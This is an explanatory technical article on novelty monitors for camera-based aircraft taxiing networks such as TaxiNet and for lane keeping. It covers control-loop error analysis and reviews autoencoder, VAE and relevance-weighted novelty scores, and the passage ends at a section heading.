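# Novelty monitors for vision-based aircraft taxiing and lane keeping

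## The taxiing network, its control loop and what a novelty monitor does

Taxiing is an aircraft's movement on the ground between gate and runway. Pilots mostly do it by eye, following a painted centreline. To automate this, a neural network can estimate the aircraft's position relative to the line from each camera image, and a controller can turn that estimate into a steering command. The network learns from example images, and its estimates can be badly wrong on images unlike them. A novelty monitor is a second program that runs alongside the network and gives each image a score that rises as the image looks less like the training data. When the score is high enough, the monitor raises an alarm and the aircraft takes a safe action, called the fallback, which is usually slowing down or stopping.

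The monitor is useful only if high scores coincide with large errors by the network and the response to the alarm keeps the aircraft on the runway. Much of the research on both points uses a taxiing network called TaxiNet as its test case.

### Where TaxiNet comes from

Boeing developed TaxiNet under Assured Autonomy, a program that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced in August 2017. According to DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* (2017), existing safety standards rely on rigorous design and testing before a system enters service, and assume that the system does not learn afterwards. Machine learning fits these standards badly because its behaviour is hard to predict and comes without mathematical guarantees. The program's goal was "continual assurance", meaning a safety case that engineers make provisionally at design time and then monitor, update and evaluate while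 the system operates. A novelty monitor contributes to this assurance during operation. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal describes a demonstration with runtime monitors that Collins Aerospace and its partners built on Boeing's taxiing platform.

TaxiNet's camera sits on the aircraft's right wing and faces forward, so that the runway and the nose are both in view. The network estimates two quantities from each image. Cross-track error (CTE) is the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline, in metres; *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) measures it from the nose wheel. Heading error (HE) is the angle between the aircraft's heading and the centreline. Both errors describe the aircraft's true state, so an aircraft 3 m off the centreline has a CTE of 3 m however well the network performs. The estimation error is the difference between the true state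 and the network's estimate.

Researchers have mostly worked with TaxiNet in X-Plane 11, a commercial flight simulator that renders the camera images and computes the aircraft's motion. The usual scene is a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, a single-engine turboprop, on runway 04 of Grant County International Airport in Washington State. *Input Prioritization for Testing Neural Networks* (2019) cites the cost of running a real aircraft as the reason for simulating. Simulation also gives researchers the exact CTE and HE for every image and lets them change the time of day or the weather without changing anything else.

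Boeing has since tested automated taxiing on a real aircraft, a Cessna Caravan, at a NASA facility in California, with the pilots largely hands off the controls (Boeing, 2025). One reason it gave was that ground operations account for more than 10% of commercial airplane fatalities. *Joby just flew a plane 3,199 miles across the US* (TechSpot, September 2026) reported that another company's Caravan had crossed the country and handled its own taxiing along the way. TaxiNet was built only as a research prototype, and it is valuable because so many groups have tried to make it fail or guard it against failure.

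### One name, several networks

Those groups did not all use the same network. *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (Sharma, Azizan and Pavone, 2021) uses a ResNet18, a standard image-recognition network, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs CTE and HE. It has 11,177,538 weights, takes colour images of 260 × 300 pixels, and was fine-tuned only on simulated images of 9 a.m. in clear weather. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a different network, provided by industrial collaborators, with around 100 layers and a little over two million parameters.

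*Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020) uses a much smaller network. The paper crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the image to grey, shrinks it to 8 × 16 pixels and shifts the brightness so that the average pixel always has the same value. The resulting 128 numbers go into a network with only 32 hidden units, which has one small convolutional layer followed by two fully connected layers. The network was kept this small so that software for proving properties of networks could handle it. Some other versions output ranges instead of metres and degrees. For example, the network in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) sorts each image into one of five CTE ranges and one of three HE ranges.

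A result for "TaxiNet" therefore applies to one of these networks and may not carry over to the others. The brightness step alone could matter a good deal for a monitor. Julian and colleagues added it to help the network generalise across lighting conditions, and in 400 simulated runs under four kinds of cloud, between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m., their aircraft was never more than about 1 m from the centreline after 20 seconds. Boeing's larger network, as described below, did much worse when the light changed, though its tests also included earlier and later hours and harder starting positions. A novelty score that rises as the image darkens could therefore signal worse performance in the large network but perhaps mean very little for the small one. Discrete outputs add another difficulty, because a 40 cm error can leave the output unchanged or move it into the next range, depending on where the aircraft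 is.

### The control loop

The steering law that most of the small-network studies share appears in Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, where it serves as input to a reachability analysis, a method for computing every state the aircraft could get into. It reads

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

where p is the estimated CTE in metres, θ the estimated HE in degrees and φ the steering angle, also in degrees. Sivaramakrishnan, Pilipovsky and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, used the same law three years later. It is not necessarily Boeing's own controller.

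In each cycle of the loop, the camera takes an image, software crops and shrinks it to the network's input size, and the network outputs p and θ. The steering law combines them into φ, the nose wheel turns to that angle, and the aircraft rolls on, at 5 m/s in these studies. The camera then takes the next image from the aircraft's new position. In the set-up of Julian and colleagues, this happens once per second.

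Katz and colleagues model the aircraft's motion on the ground with two equations. In each time step Δt, the position changes by v·Δt·sin θ and the heading θ by (v/L)·Δt·tan φ, where v is the speed, φ is the steering angle and L, the distance between the front and back wheels, is 5 m. With these values, a steering angle of 1° turns the aircraft by about 1° per second, and a heading of 1° carries it sideways by about 9 cm per second. If the aircraft is 2 m off the line on the positive side and pointing straight ahead, the control law gives φ = −1.48°, which turns the nose back towards the line. As the heading grows, the law's heading term increasingly offsets its position term, which keeps the aircraft from crossing the centreline too sharply.

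The control loop is closed because the network's estimates steer the aircraft and so determine which images the network gets next. The loop can correct a mistake, since the next image shows the result of the last command. But the mistake can also grow if it takes the aircraft to a position or angle that the training images did not cover.

### What an error of a given size does

Suppose that the network gets the heading right but always places the aircraft b metres too far to the positive side. The controller then receives p + b instead of p, and the steering law becomes

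φ = −0.74(p + b) − 0.44θ.

The aircraft settles when it stops drifting (θ = 0) and stops turning (φ = 0). Putting both values into the law gives p + b = 0, or p = −b. The aircraft then rolls parallel to the centreline, b metres to one side of it, while the network's estimate is zero. Some versions use a controller with an integral term, which adds up past deviations to remove lasting ones. This would not remove the offset, because the integral term also uses the network's estimate.

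A constant bias in the heading has a similar effect. If the network's heading estimate is c degrees too high, the aircraft settles 0.44c/0.74, or about 0.6c, metres off the line. An error of 2.5 degrees therefore puts it about 1.5 metres off.

Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the centreline. Under that requirement, a position bias of half a metre is harmless, but a bias of 2 m is a failure. A monitor that detected any error would be of little use, because the network's estimates are always slightly wrong. The errors that matter are called perception faults, which are estimation errors outside the bound that the controller was designed to tolerate.

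The duration of an error also matters. Under the equations above, an aircraft that starts on the centreline takes about nine seconds to drift past 1.5 m with a constant 2 m bias, and about six seconds with a 3 m bias. But a 3 m error that lasts only one second pushes the aircraft about 30 cm off the line before it recovers. A monitor therefore has a few seconds to respond to a persistent error and need not react to every bad frame.

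Real errors are less regular than a constant bias. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues added random noise to every pixel of the shrunken image, started the aircraft 5 m off the centreline at an angle of 10°, and recorded its position 100 m further on. From 381 runs, they could not confirm that the aircraft ended within 1 m of the centreline at least 90% of the time. They could confirm the 90% rate only by widening the limit to 1.9 m with one statistical method and 2.25 m with another.

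### Changing the light

The best evidence of how unfamiliar conditions affect the whole control loop comes from *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by Berkeley and Boeing. The researchers used VerifAI, a toolkit that searches a simulator for conditions under which a system breaks its requirements. Boeing gave the Berkeley team an initial version of TaxiNet without describing its training images, so that the testers would not know in advance which conditions the images lacked.

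Each test placed the aircraft on the runway and let TaxiNet steer for 30 seconds. The tests varied the time of day between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., the type of cloud (six kinds, from clear to stormy), the rain, and the starting position and angle. Because the aircraft could start as much as 8 m from the centreline, Fremont and colleagues relaxed the requirement so that the aircraft had ten seconds to get within 1.5 m and then had to stay there.

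In over 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met this requirement 55.2% of the time, and in 9.1% of the runs the aircraft left the runway. The researchers then repeated the failed cases but gave the controller the true CTE and HE instead of the network's estimates. Every failure disappeared, so the cause was estimation errors rather than the controller.

Lighting had a large effect on TaxiNet, which did well in the late morning and failed consistently in the early morning. At 8 a.m. it performed much worse under dark stratus cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 p.m. it performed worse under a clear sky. The aircraft's own shadow explains the 2 p.m. result. The shadow enters the image shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon, but it is faint under cloud. When the researchers switched off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon performance went away.

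Fremont and colleagues then retrained the network on images from the full range of hours and weather, keeping the number of images and the training settings the same. The share of successful runs rose to 82% and no longer depended on time of day or cloud. They do not list the original training conditions, so we have to infer that the early-morning and shadow images were unfamiliar to the first network. The inference is strong because the retraining changed little apart from the variety of the images. Unfamiliar images do not explain all the failures, since some runs began at extreme angles or far from the line and were hard in any light.

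### The same problem on the road

Lane keeping is the equivalent task for a car, which has to stay between the lane markings using a camera that looks through the windscreen. A network can estimate the car's offset from the middle of the lane and its angle to the lane, as TaxiNet does for an aircraft on a runway, and leave the steering to a separate controller. Many driving networks instead turn the image directly into a steering angle.

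The two designs are closely related. Julian and colleagues first trained their small network to estimate position and heading. Because its last layer and their steering law were both linear, they then merged them to make a network that turned an image directly into a rudder command. The merged network behaved the same on the runway, but it no longer output estimates of position and heading that could be inspected.

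The difference matters a lot when judging a monitor. If the network estimates a position, each image has one right answer in metres, and the error can be found by subtraction. A steering angle has no single right answer, because two good drivers may steer differently at the same spot and both stay in lane. Researchers therefore have to compare the network with a reference driver, or wait and see whether the car leaves the lane. Errors in position and heading can also cancel. With the law above, placing the aircraft 1 m too far to one side while misjudging the heading by 1.7° in the other direction leaves the steering angle almost exactly right, so a large error in a test of the position estimates would not show up in a test of the steering.

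### What a novelty monitor infers

A monitor cannot compute the network's error while the aircraft is taxiing, because that would require the true position. If the true position were available, the network would be unnecessary. The monitor therefore has to use a quantity it can compute without the true position. A novelty monitor uses the novelty score, which is low for images like the training data and higher the less they resemble it. Images from conditions that the training data did not cover are called out-of-distribution (OOD). For example, images taken on a cloudy evening are OOD for the network that Sharma and colleagues trained on clear mornings.

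Every monitor of this kind relies on the inference that if an image is unfamiliar, the estimation error is large. Sharma and colleagues say nearly the same when they describe their goal as detecting inputs that are far from the training data and "thus likely to result in incorrect and overconfident predictions". The inference can fail because the score measures how unfamiliar the image is, not the estimation error that the aircraft's safety depends on.

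The monitor can be wrong in two ways. A false alarm is an alarm without a perception fault, which makes the aircraft brake unnecessarily, perhaps with traffic behind it. A miss is a perception fault without a timely alarm. An alarm that comes after the aircraft has passed its limit still counts as a miss, because it is too late to help. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into timely alarms but causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse.

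Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare scores without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. If three images with faults score 9, 7 and 4, and four images without faults score 6, 5, 3 and 2, the image with faults scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. The AUROC is 1 when every image with faults scores higher than every image without, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average.

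The meaning of the AUROC depends on which images count as positives. If they are images from new weather or a new time of day, it measures how well the score detects unfamiliarity. It tests the inference from unfamiliarity to error only if the positives are images with large estimation errors. In both cases the AUROC is computed over single images, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a ten-minute taxi would bring or whether the aircraft would have stopped in time.

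The taxiing studies already contain cases that do not fit the inference from novelty to error. Fremont and colleagues at first tested TaxiNet with a tyre mark that a custom plugin drew onto the runway, but they dropped the mark because its effect was negligible. If a novelty score rose at that mark, it would be a false alarm. Julian and colleagues found the opposite case, in which changing each pixel by no more than 2.8% of its range at every step steered the aircraft off the taxiway in 26 steps. Their search picked the most harmful changes, so weather is unlikely to produce them, but they show that a small departure from a familiar image can come with a large error.

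The most awkward case for a novelty monitor is the place where another runway crosses the test runway, about 1,450 m along. The crossing hides the centreline and the edge markings, and the original TaxiNet veered off there. Retraining on images from the whole runway, including the crossing, did not fix the problem. After Fremont and colleagues added more images from that stretch, the aircraft rarely left the runway but still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. Because the crossing was by then part of the training data, a monitor that detected only unfamiliar images could well have raised no alarm there.

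## Scores from image reconstruction

A monitor can measure how unfamiliar an image is by using an autoencoder, a network whose only task is to reproduce the image it receives. The difference between the image and the copy, called the reconstruction error, serves as the novelty score. The autoencoder gets no information about the aircraft's position and plays no part in steering.

### How an autoencoder produces a score

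An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which reduces the image to a short list of numbers called the latent code, and a decoder, which builds an image from that list. The list is far too short to hold every pixel. For example, *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (Chen, Yoon and Shao, 2019) describes an autoencoder that passes 9,600 pixels through a layer of 16 numbers.

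Engineers train the autoencoder on the same images as the perception network, adjusting its weights to make the copies as close to the originals as possible. This requires no labels because the target output is the input image itself. Because the code contains so few numbers, the autoencoder can copy well only by relying on what the training images have in common. On a runway, that would be grey tarmac in the lower half of the image, a pale line running towards the horizon and grass on both sides. The code then only has to record details such as the line's position and the scene's brightness. If a new image doesn't fit this pattern, no code describes it well, and the decoder produces a blurred or more typical scene.

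The usual score is the mean squared error,

s = (1/K) · Σ (xₖ − yₖ)²

where K is the number of pixels, xₖ the brightness of pixel k in the image and yₖ its brightness in the copy. Suppose that a strip of four pixels has the values 0.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.2, the second pixel being part of the centreline, and that the copy has 0.3, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2. The squared differences add up to 0.02, so the score is 0.005. At dusk the same strip might have the values 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. An autoencoder trained on daylight images could return something close to a daylight strip, say 0.2, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2. The squared differences now add up to 0.12 and the score is 0.03, six times as high.

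A common threshold is the 99th percentile of the scores on the training images, so 1% of those images score above it. If a taxiing network processes one image per second, a ten-minute taxi in conditions that match the training images would produce about six false alarms. Practical monitors therefore combine several scores before raising an alarm.

Training lowers the reconstruction error on familiar images. Engineers rely on the error being higher on unfamiliar images, but training does nothing to ensure this, and it isn't always the case.

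### Guarding a learned navigation system

Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021), in *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, trace the basic method to Japkowicz and colleagues, who published it in the 1990s. Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, used it to protect a model race car that steered by camera in a hallway and used a network to help avoid collisions. If an image's reconstruction error was above the 99th percentile of the training errors, the car stopped relying on the network and went back to a cautious behaviour that was safe without it. In familiar kinds of environment, the car could drive 50% faster than the cautious behaviour allowed.

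The robot also collected new training images in unfamiliar places while driving cautiously. Richter's doctoral thesis from the same year, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, describes how the system could start with no training and gradually become familiar with more places. An aircraft could collect images in the same way, but the approach only works if further training makes the network accurate as well as making the scene familiar. In the TaxiNet tests, further training did this only partly at the runway crossing.

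A false alarm also disrupted Richter and Roy's robot very little, because it could carry on at a lower speed. An aircraft with no other way to find the centreline has to slow down or stop.

According to Chen and colleagues, Richter and Roy pointed out that their environment was highly structured and that more varied scenes would be harder. A runway is probably closer to a hallway than to a city street in this respect, which favours the method. Researchers have since used autoencoders to predict lane departures in driving simulators and to stop a taxiing aircraft.

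### Several copies instead of one

Many later monitors use a variational autoencoder (VAE). For each number in the latent code, its encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of a single value. The program then draws a random number from the bell curve with that mean and standard deviation and passes it to the decoder, so the same image gives a slightly different copy each time. Training minimises the loss

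L = −E[log p(x|z)] + KL[q(z|x) ‖ p(z)]

where x is the image, z the latent code, q(z|x) the distribution that the encoder outputs and p(x|z) the probability that the decoder assigns to the original image given that code. The first term is the reconstruction error in the form of a probability. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's distribution is from p(z), a fixed bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each latent number it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²), which is zero when μ = 0 and σ = 1. This term keeps the codes of the training images close together, so that a random draw near any of them still decodes into a plausible image.

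Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving*, used a VAE both to steer and to monitor. They recorded about four hours of driving around Boston with a Toyota Prius and trained a VAE with 25 latent variables, one of which had to match the curvature of the human driver's path. Their loss was a weighted sum of the squared steering error (weight 0.033), the absolute reconstruction error (0.1) and the divergence term (0.001). The steering loss was 14% higher than that of an ordinary steering network with almost the same layers.

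To compute the novelty score, the program made 20 copies of each image and calculated the mean and standard deviation of each pixel across them. It then divided each real pixel's distance from the mean by the standard deviation and averaged the results over the image. A pixel that is off by 0.1 adds 2 to the sum if its standard deviation is 0.05, but only 0.5 if its standard deviation is 0.2. The score therefore gives less weight to errors in details that the decoder reproduces inconsistently, such as the distant horizon or snow beside the road.

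Amini and colleagues trained on daytime driving and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training scores. The monitor flagged 97% of night frames and all frames from a camera malfunction that had upset the white balance. These results are strong evidence that the score detects unfamiliar images, but they are not evidence about steering, because the night test did not measure steering error. The VAE's own spread for the steering value is more informative about steering. It was about 18 times larger for the images with the worst steering predictions than for those with the best. The threshold was also low enough to flag 5% of the training frames, which is more than one per second at the camera's 30 frames per second.

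Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, monitored a network that outputs a distance in metres, which makes their experiment more similar to TaxiNet. In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the network estimated the distance to a stopped car ahead, and a second network chose the braking force from that distance and the car's speed. All training images had light rain, between 0 and 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. Heavier rain changed only the images, not the tyres' grip, so any harm had to come through the network. The distance network's average error on ordinary test images was 0.56 m. In one episode with heavier rain, the error reached almost 11 m and the car hit the one in front.

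The monitor made between 5 and 20 copies of each image, computed the squared error of each copy, and combined these errors into an alarm using conformal calibration and a running sum. Cai and Koutsoukos ran 108 episodes with familiar rain and 92 in which the rain level went above 20. All six settings of the monitor raised an alarm in all 92, on average just under a second after the rain level passed 20. In the 108 familiar episodes, four settings raised no alarms and the other two raised two each.

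However, the researchers counted false alarms and misses by whether the rain went above 20, not by the distance error, and rain above 20 is not the same as a perception fault. They also ended each run at the alarm, so the experiment doesn't show whether braking then would have prevented the collision. At the starting speed of 90 to 100 km/h, the car travels at least 25 m in a second.

### Errors in the wrong pixels

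The squared-error score counts every pixel equally, but only a few pixels show the aircraft's position. For example, suppose the grass in a grey image of 260 × 300 pixels (78,000 in all) has turned brown since training, and the copy is wrong by 0.1 on 20,000 grass pixels. This adds 200 to the sum of squared differences. If workers have also sealed a crack next to the centreline, leaving a stripe of 300 pixels that the network could mistake for the line, and the copy is wrong by 0.5 on each of them, the stripe adds only 75, so the harmless change raises the score more than twice as much as the dangerous one.

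Cai and Koutsoukos saw a mild case of this in a familiar episode, when the VAE reconstructed a speed-limit sign poorly. The score rose until the car had passed the sign, although the sign had nothing to do with the distance to the car ahead. In a second experiment, they tested the monitor on lines painted on the road to mislead a steering network. The monitor detected the attack in all 105 episodes, but the car crashed in only 69. Cai and Koutsoukos left open whether the images alone could distinguish those episodes from the 36 without a crash.

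McAllister, Kahn and colleagues (2018) provide the best measurement of the problem in *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty*. They give the example of a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. In a building with black ceilings, the novelty score would rise at once, although the ceiling has no effect on collisions. Using data from a radio-controlled car, they trained on 53,018 short motions in one building and tested on 29,138 in another. They assumed that human help, which a monitor could trigger, would always prevent a crash, and they compared monitors that triggered the same amount of help.

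| Share of time driving without help | Crashes averted by VAE likelihood alone | Crashes averted by an ordinary collision predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.6% | 85.3% |
| 70% | 13.3% | 73.9% |
| 90% | 7.6% | 50.7% |

The VAE likelihood is the probabilistic form of reconstruction error, so the middle column can be read as a result for reconstruction scores. Requesting help at random half of the time should avert roughly half of the crashes, but the likelihood monitor averted less than a quarter. The novelty score must have tended to be low just before a crash. One possible reason is that a wall directly ahead fills the image with a plain surface, which is easy to reconstruct, though McAllister and colleagues did not test this. Combining the likelihood with the collision predictor averted fewer crashes than using the predictor alone.

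Other experiments confirm that an autoencoder can copy unfamiliar images well. Chen, Yoon and Shao (2020), in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*, trained one on images of California streets and tested it on images of an indoor track for a model car. The track was so plain that its images had a lower reconstruction error than the training images. Rausch and colleagues repeated a test by Richter and Roy in which an autoencoder trained on handwritten digits flags letters as novel, and it worked perfectly. But when they left three of the ten digits out of the training images, the autoencoder failed to flag 83% of the images of those three, presumably because they consist of the same kinds of strokes as the other seven. A runway with a second painted line could be a similar case, since it is made of familiar parts.

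Even a change in lighting does not reliably raise the score. When Chen and colleagues brightened road images in the 2020 study, as strong sun would, the steering predictions got worse but the autoencoders' reconstruction scores did not reflect the change. That would be a serious gap for Boeing's version of TaxiNet, which failed in the early morning and in afternoon shadow.

### Reconstructing a saliency map

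In their 2019 paper, Chen and colleagues tried to remove irrelevant pixels before passing the image to the autoencoder. They used a network that predicts a steering angle from a road image, and computed a saliency map showing how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. Their method, VisualBackProp, averages the activity in each convolutional layer and combines these averages from the deepest layer back to the image. The map highlights the edges of the road when the network has been properly trained, but not when it has been trained on random steering angles, so it depends on what the network learned and not only on the image.

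The autoencoder then learned to copy these maps instead of the images. Clouds and shop signs mostly disappear from the maps, so they can no longer raise the score. An unfamiliar image tends to give a garbled map, which the autoencoder copies badly, because the image lacks the features that the steering network learned to detect.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the squared error with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of the two images. For a patch x of 11 × 11 pixels and its copy y,

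SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)]

where μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² its variance, σₓᵧ the covariance of the two patches, and c₁ and c₂ small constants that prevent division by zero. A value of 1 means a perfect copy and 0 means no correspondence, so here a low value signals novelty. The covariance is large only if the two patches are light and dark in the same places. To show the difference, Chen and colleagues changed one image in two ways with nearly the same squared error, 91.7 for added noise and 90.6 for extra brightness. The SSIM was 0.64 for the noisy image and 0.98 for the brighter one.

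They tested the method on a dataset of over 45,000 images from real driving in Mountain View, California, published by the education company Udacity, and on images from their own model car on an indoor track. They trained on the street images, then scored 500 held-out street images and 500 track images. The average SSIM was about 0.7 for the street images and almost 0 for the track images, and the monitor flagged every track image. SSIM separated the two sets best, followed by squared error on the saliency maps and then squared error on the original images. The separation was smaller for street images with added noise, because the lane markings still showed in the saliency maps.

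A street and an indoor track look very different, so this was an easy test. It also didn't measure steering error, and Chen and colleagues state that they did not aim to determine whether the network's output was correct. Their choice of SSIM is also questionable for taxiing. They welcomed its tolerance of brightness changes because networks usually cope better with these than with noise, but in a paper a year later they found that brightness did affect the steering.

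### Weighting each pixel by its relevance

Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, kept the original image and changed how much each pixel counts. Their score is

s = (1/HWC) · Σ r(h,w) · [x(h,w,c) − y(h,w,c)]²

for an image of height H and width W with C colour channels, where the sum runs over all pixels and channels. The weight r(h,w) is the pixel's relevance to the network's output. A method called layer-wise relevance propagation computes it by working backwards through the network, from the output to the pixels. In the runway example, a relevance of 0.05 for the grass and 1 for the sealed crack would reduce the grass's contribution from 200 to 10 and leave the crack's at 75.

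Cai and colleagues also trained the distance network and the autoencoder together, as a VAE for regression. One part of the model, the regressor, estimates the distance c from the image. A further part, the latent generator, outputs the distribution of latent codes to expect at that distance, p(z|c), which replaces the fixed bell curve of an ordinary VAE. The loss has three terms:

L = KL[q(c|x) ‖ p(c)] − E[log p(x|z)] + E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|c))]

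The first term brings the estimated distance closer to the true one, the second improves the reconstructed image, and the third brings the image's latent code closer to those associated with the estimated distance. Cai, Li and Koutsoukos (2020) had used the same kind of model in *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder for Regression* to detect images that an attacker had altered. Joint training is used because a change may affect the outputs without affecting how the images look.

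The test was again emergency braking in CARLA, with 15,920 training images. On ordinary images the distance estimates were now wrong by only 0.06 m on average. Cai and colleagues distinguish three kinds of dataset shift, which is any difference between the data in training and in use:

- In a covariate shift, the images change but the right answer for a given image does not. Their example was heavy rain, between 30 and 100 on the simulator's scale. In one such episode the estimation error went above 15 m.
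- In a target shift, the answers occur with different frequencies, while the images that go with each answer look the same. The researchers removed all distances between 15 and 45 m from the training data and then tested on the full range.
- In a label concept shift, the relation between image and answer changes. They doubled the size of the car ahead, so that it appeared much closer than it was.

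The results, with ranges for monitors that made 5, 10 or 20 copies per image, were as follows.

| Episodes | Unweighted score | Relevance-weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar conditions, alarm raised | 0 of 50 | 3 to 4 of 50 |
| Heavy rain, no alarm | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Distances missing from training, no alarm | 11 to 14 of 50 | 2 to 3 of 50 |
| Double-size car, no alarm | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

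Weighting helped most with the distances missing from the training data. These are the hardest case for plain reconstruction because a car 30 m away on a familiar road looks much like one at 10 or 50 m, and an autoencoder can probably reconstruct it from what it learned at those distances. The equivalent in taxiing is an aircraft further from the centreline than in any training image, under ordinary light. Weighting also gave an earlier alarm in the double-size-car episode that Cai and colleagues plotted.

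The weighted score also raised false alarms in 6 to 8% of familiar episodes, while the unweighted score raised none. The formula may explain this. It divides by the number of pixels instead of the total relevance, so the score rises whenever more of the image becomes relevant, even if the reconstruction is no worse. Cai and colleagues observed this near the end of a familiar episode, when the car ahead filled much of the image. Dividing by the total relevance might remove some of these alarms, but they did not try it.

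Cai and colleagues concede that taking the output into account through joint training brought no significant improvement over methods that use only the input. Their score still measures how well the decoder copied the pixels, and the output affects it only through the relevance map and the way training arranges the latent codes. For an existing network such as TaxiNet, joint training would also mean either replacing the network or running a second regressor next to it. In the second case, the relevance map would describe the second regressor, not the network that steers the aircraft.

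### When the relevance map is wrong

A relevance map comes from the network that the monitor is supposed to check, and it shows which pixels influenced the estimate, not necessarily which ones should have. In some cases this does no harm. If the aircraft's shadow disturbs the position estimate, as it did in the afternoon tests of TaxiNet, the map should highlight the shadow, and a poor reconstruction of the shadow will then count heavily in the score.

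Weighting removes irrelevant novelty from the score, but it also removes relevant novelty that the network has failed to respond to. Suppose rubber marks cover a stretch of the centreline and the network's estimate comes to depend on the runway edge instead. The map gives the edge a high weight and the covered line a low one. The edge looks normal and the autoencoder copies it well, so the weighted score stays low even if the estimate is wrong by metres. An unweighted score might have risen at the rubber marks.

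The saliency map can also become meaningless on an unfamiliar image. Chen and colleagues' method has some protection against this because its autoencoder reconstructs the map, so a strange map raises the score. Cai and colleagues use the map only to weight pixels, so a strange map just shifts the weight to other pixels. But reconstructing the map can miss wrong answers, because a network can give one while producing an ordinary map. In one example from Chen and colleagues' 2020 experiments, tiny image changes designed to mislead the steering network moved its predicted angle from 0 to 26 degrees. Saliency maps helped the autoencoders separate such images from the training images, but the two groups' scores still overlapped considerably.

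A relevance map doesn't help when an image looks normal and only its meaning has changed. A camera knocked 2.5 degrees sideways, for example, produces images much like those from an aircraft with a different heading, at least for the small version of TaxiNet, whose images leave out the aircraft's nose. An autoencoder would reconstruct these images well. Under the steering law described earlier, the aircraft would settle about 1.5 m off the centreline, at Boeing's limit.

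### Comparing estimates instead of pixels

Another remedy keeps the autoencoder but compares the perception network's outputs for the original image and the reconstruction. For a taxiing aircraft, the score would be the difference between the two cross-track error estimates, in metres. If the autoencoder turns brown grass green but the two estimates are equal, the score is zero.

Rausch and colleagues first redesigned their autoencoder, mainly by reducing its narrowest layer from 50 numbers to 7, which cut the share of unfamiliar digits it failed to flag from 83% to 8%. They then compared the predicted class of each image with that of its copy, and the monitor flagged every unfamiliar digit and every letter, but also 20 of 100 familiar digits. They argue that false alarms are less critical than misses. That is reasonable for collecting training data, but false alarms on one in five familiar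 images are too many for an aircraft that stops at each alarm.

The method of McAllister and colleagues is similar. They drew several copies of each image from a VAE, passed them all to the collision predictor and had the car ask for help when the predicted collision was near or the predictions disagreed. For the ordinary predictor in the table above, using the copies raised the share of crashes averted from 85.3% to 87.5% when the car drove without help half of the time, and from 50.7% to 50.8% when it did so 90% of the time. These gains are small, but novelty scores from the same VAE were nearly useless. McAllister and colleagues warn that the encoder is a network trained on familiar images and can fail on unfamiliar ones. Comparing estimates also cannot reveal an error that is the same for the image and the copy.

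In 2020, Chen and colleagues replaced reconstruction with a second network, trained to predict the size of the steering error from the saliency map and ten numbers taken from near the end of the steering network. They altered some of its training images to cause errors. When they brightened images, an alteration not used in training, the predicted error rose with the real one. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies a similar idea to networks that plan a car's path. In simulation, braking to a standstill whenever the predicted risk was high reduced the collision rate of one planner, UniAD, from 63.9% to 23.7%. Such monitors must be trained on examples of errors or collisions, whereas an autoencoder needs only the perception network's training images.

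## Scores from learned features and weight gradients

A neural network computes intermediate numbers, called features, as it turns an image into an estimate. A novelty score can compare features instead of pixels. Ideally, the features record what matters for the task, such as the angle of the centreline, and omit the colour of the grass, so that harmless changes raise the score less. Other methods measure how firmly the training images determined the network weights that the current estimate depends on.

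### Why TaxiNet has no confidence output

A network's own confidence could replace a separate monitor if the network is a classifier, which sorts images into categories and outputs a probability for each category. A low top probability suggests that the answer is doubtful, and Sharma and colleagues found that this worked quite well as a novelty score in tests on classifiers. The version of TaxiNet that sorts images into five CTE ranges could provide such probabilities, but the versions that output values in metres and degrees could not. They might return the same CTE, such as 1.3 m, for a clear image and for one in heavy fog.

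The reason is that engineers usually train these networks to minimise the squared difference between the estimate and the true value. *Marginally calibrated response distributions for end-to-end learning in autonomous driving* (2021) explains that, for steering networks, this is equivalent to assuming that the true values scatter around the estimate in a bell curve of the same width for every image. The width therefore contains no information about the current image. Engineers could add an output for the width, but the network would learn that from the training images too, and nothing in training would make it correct on unfamiliar ones.

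### Mapping the training images close to one point

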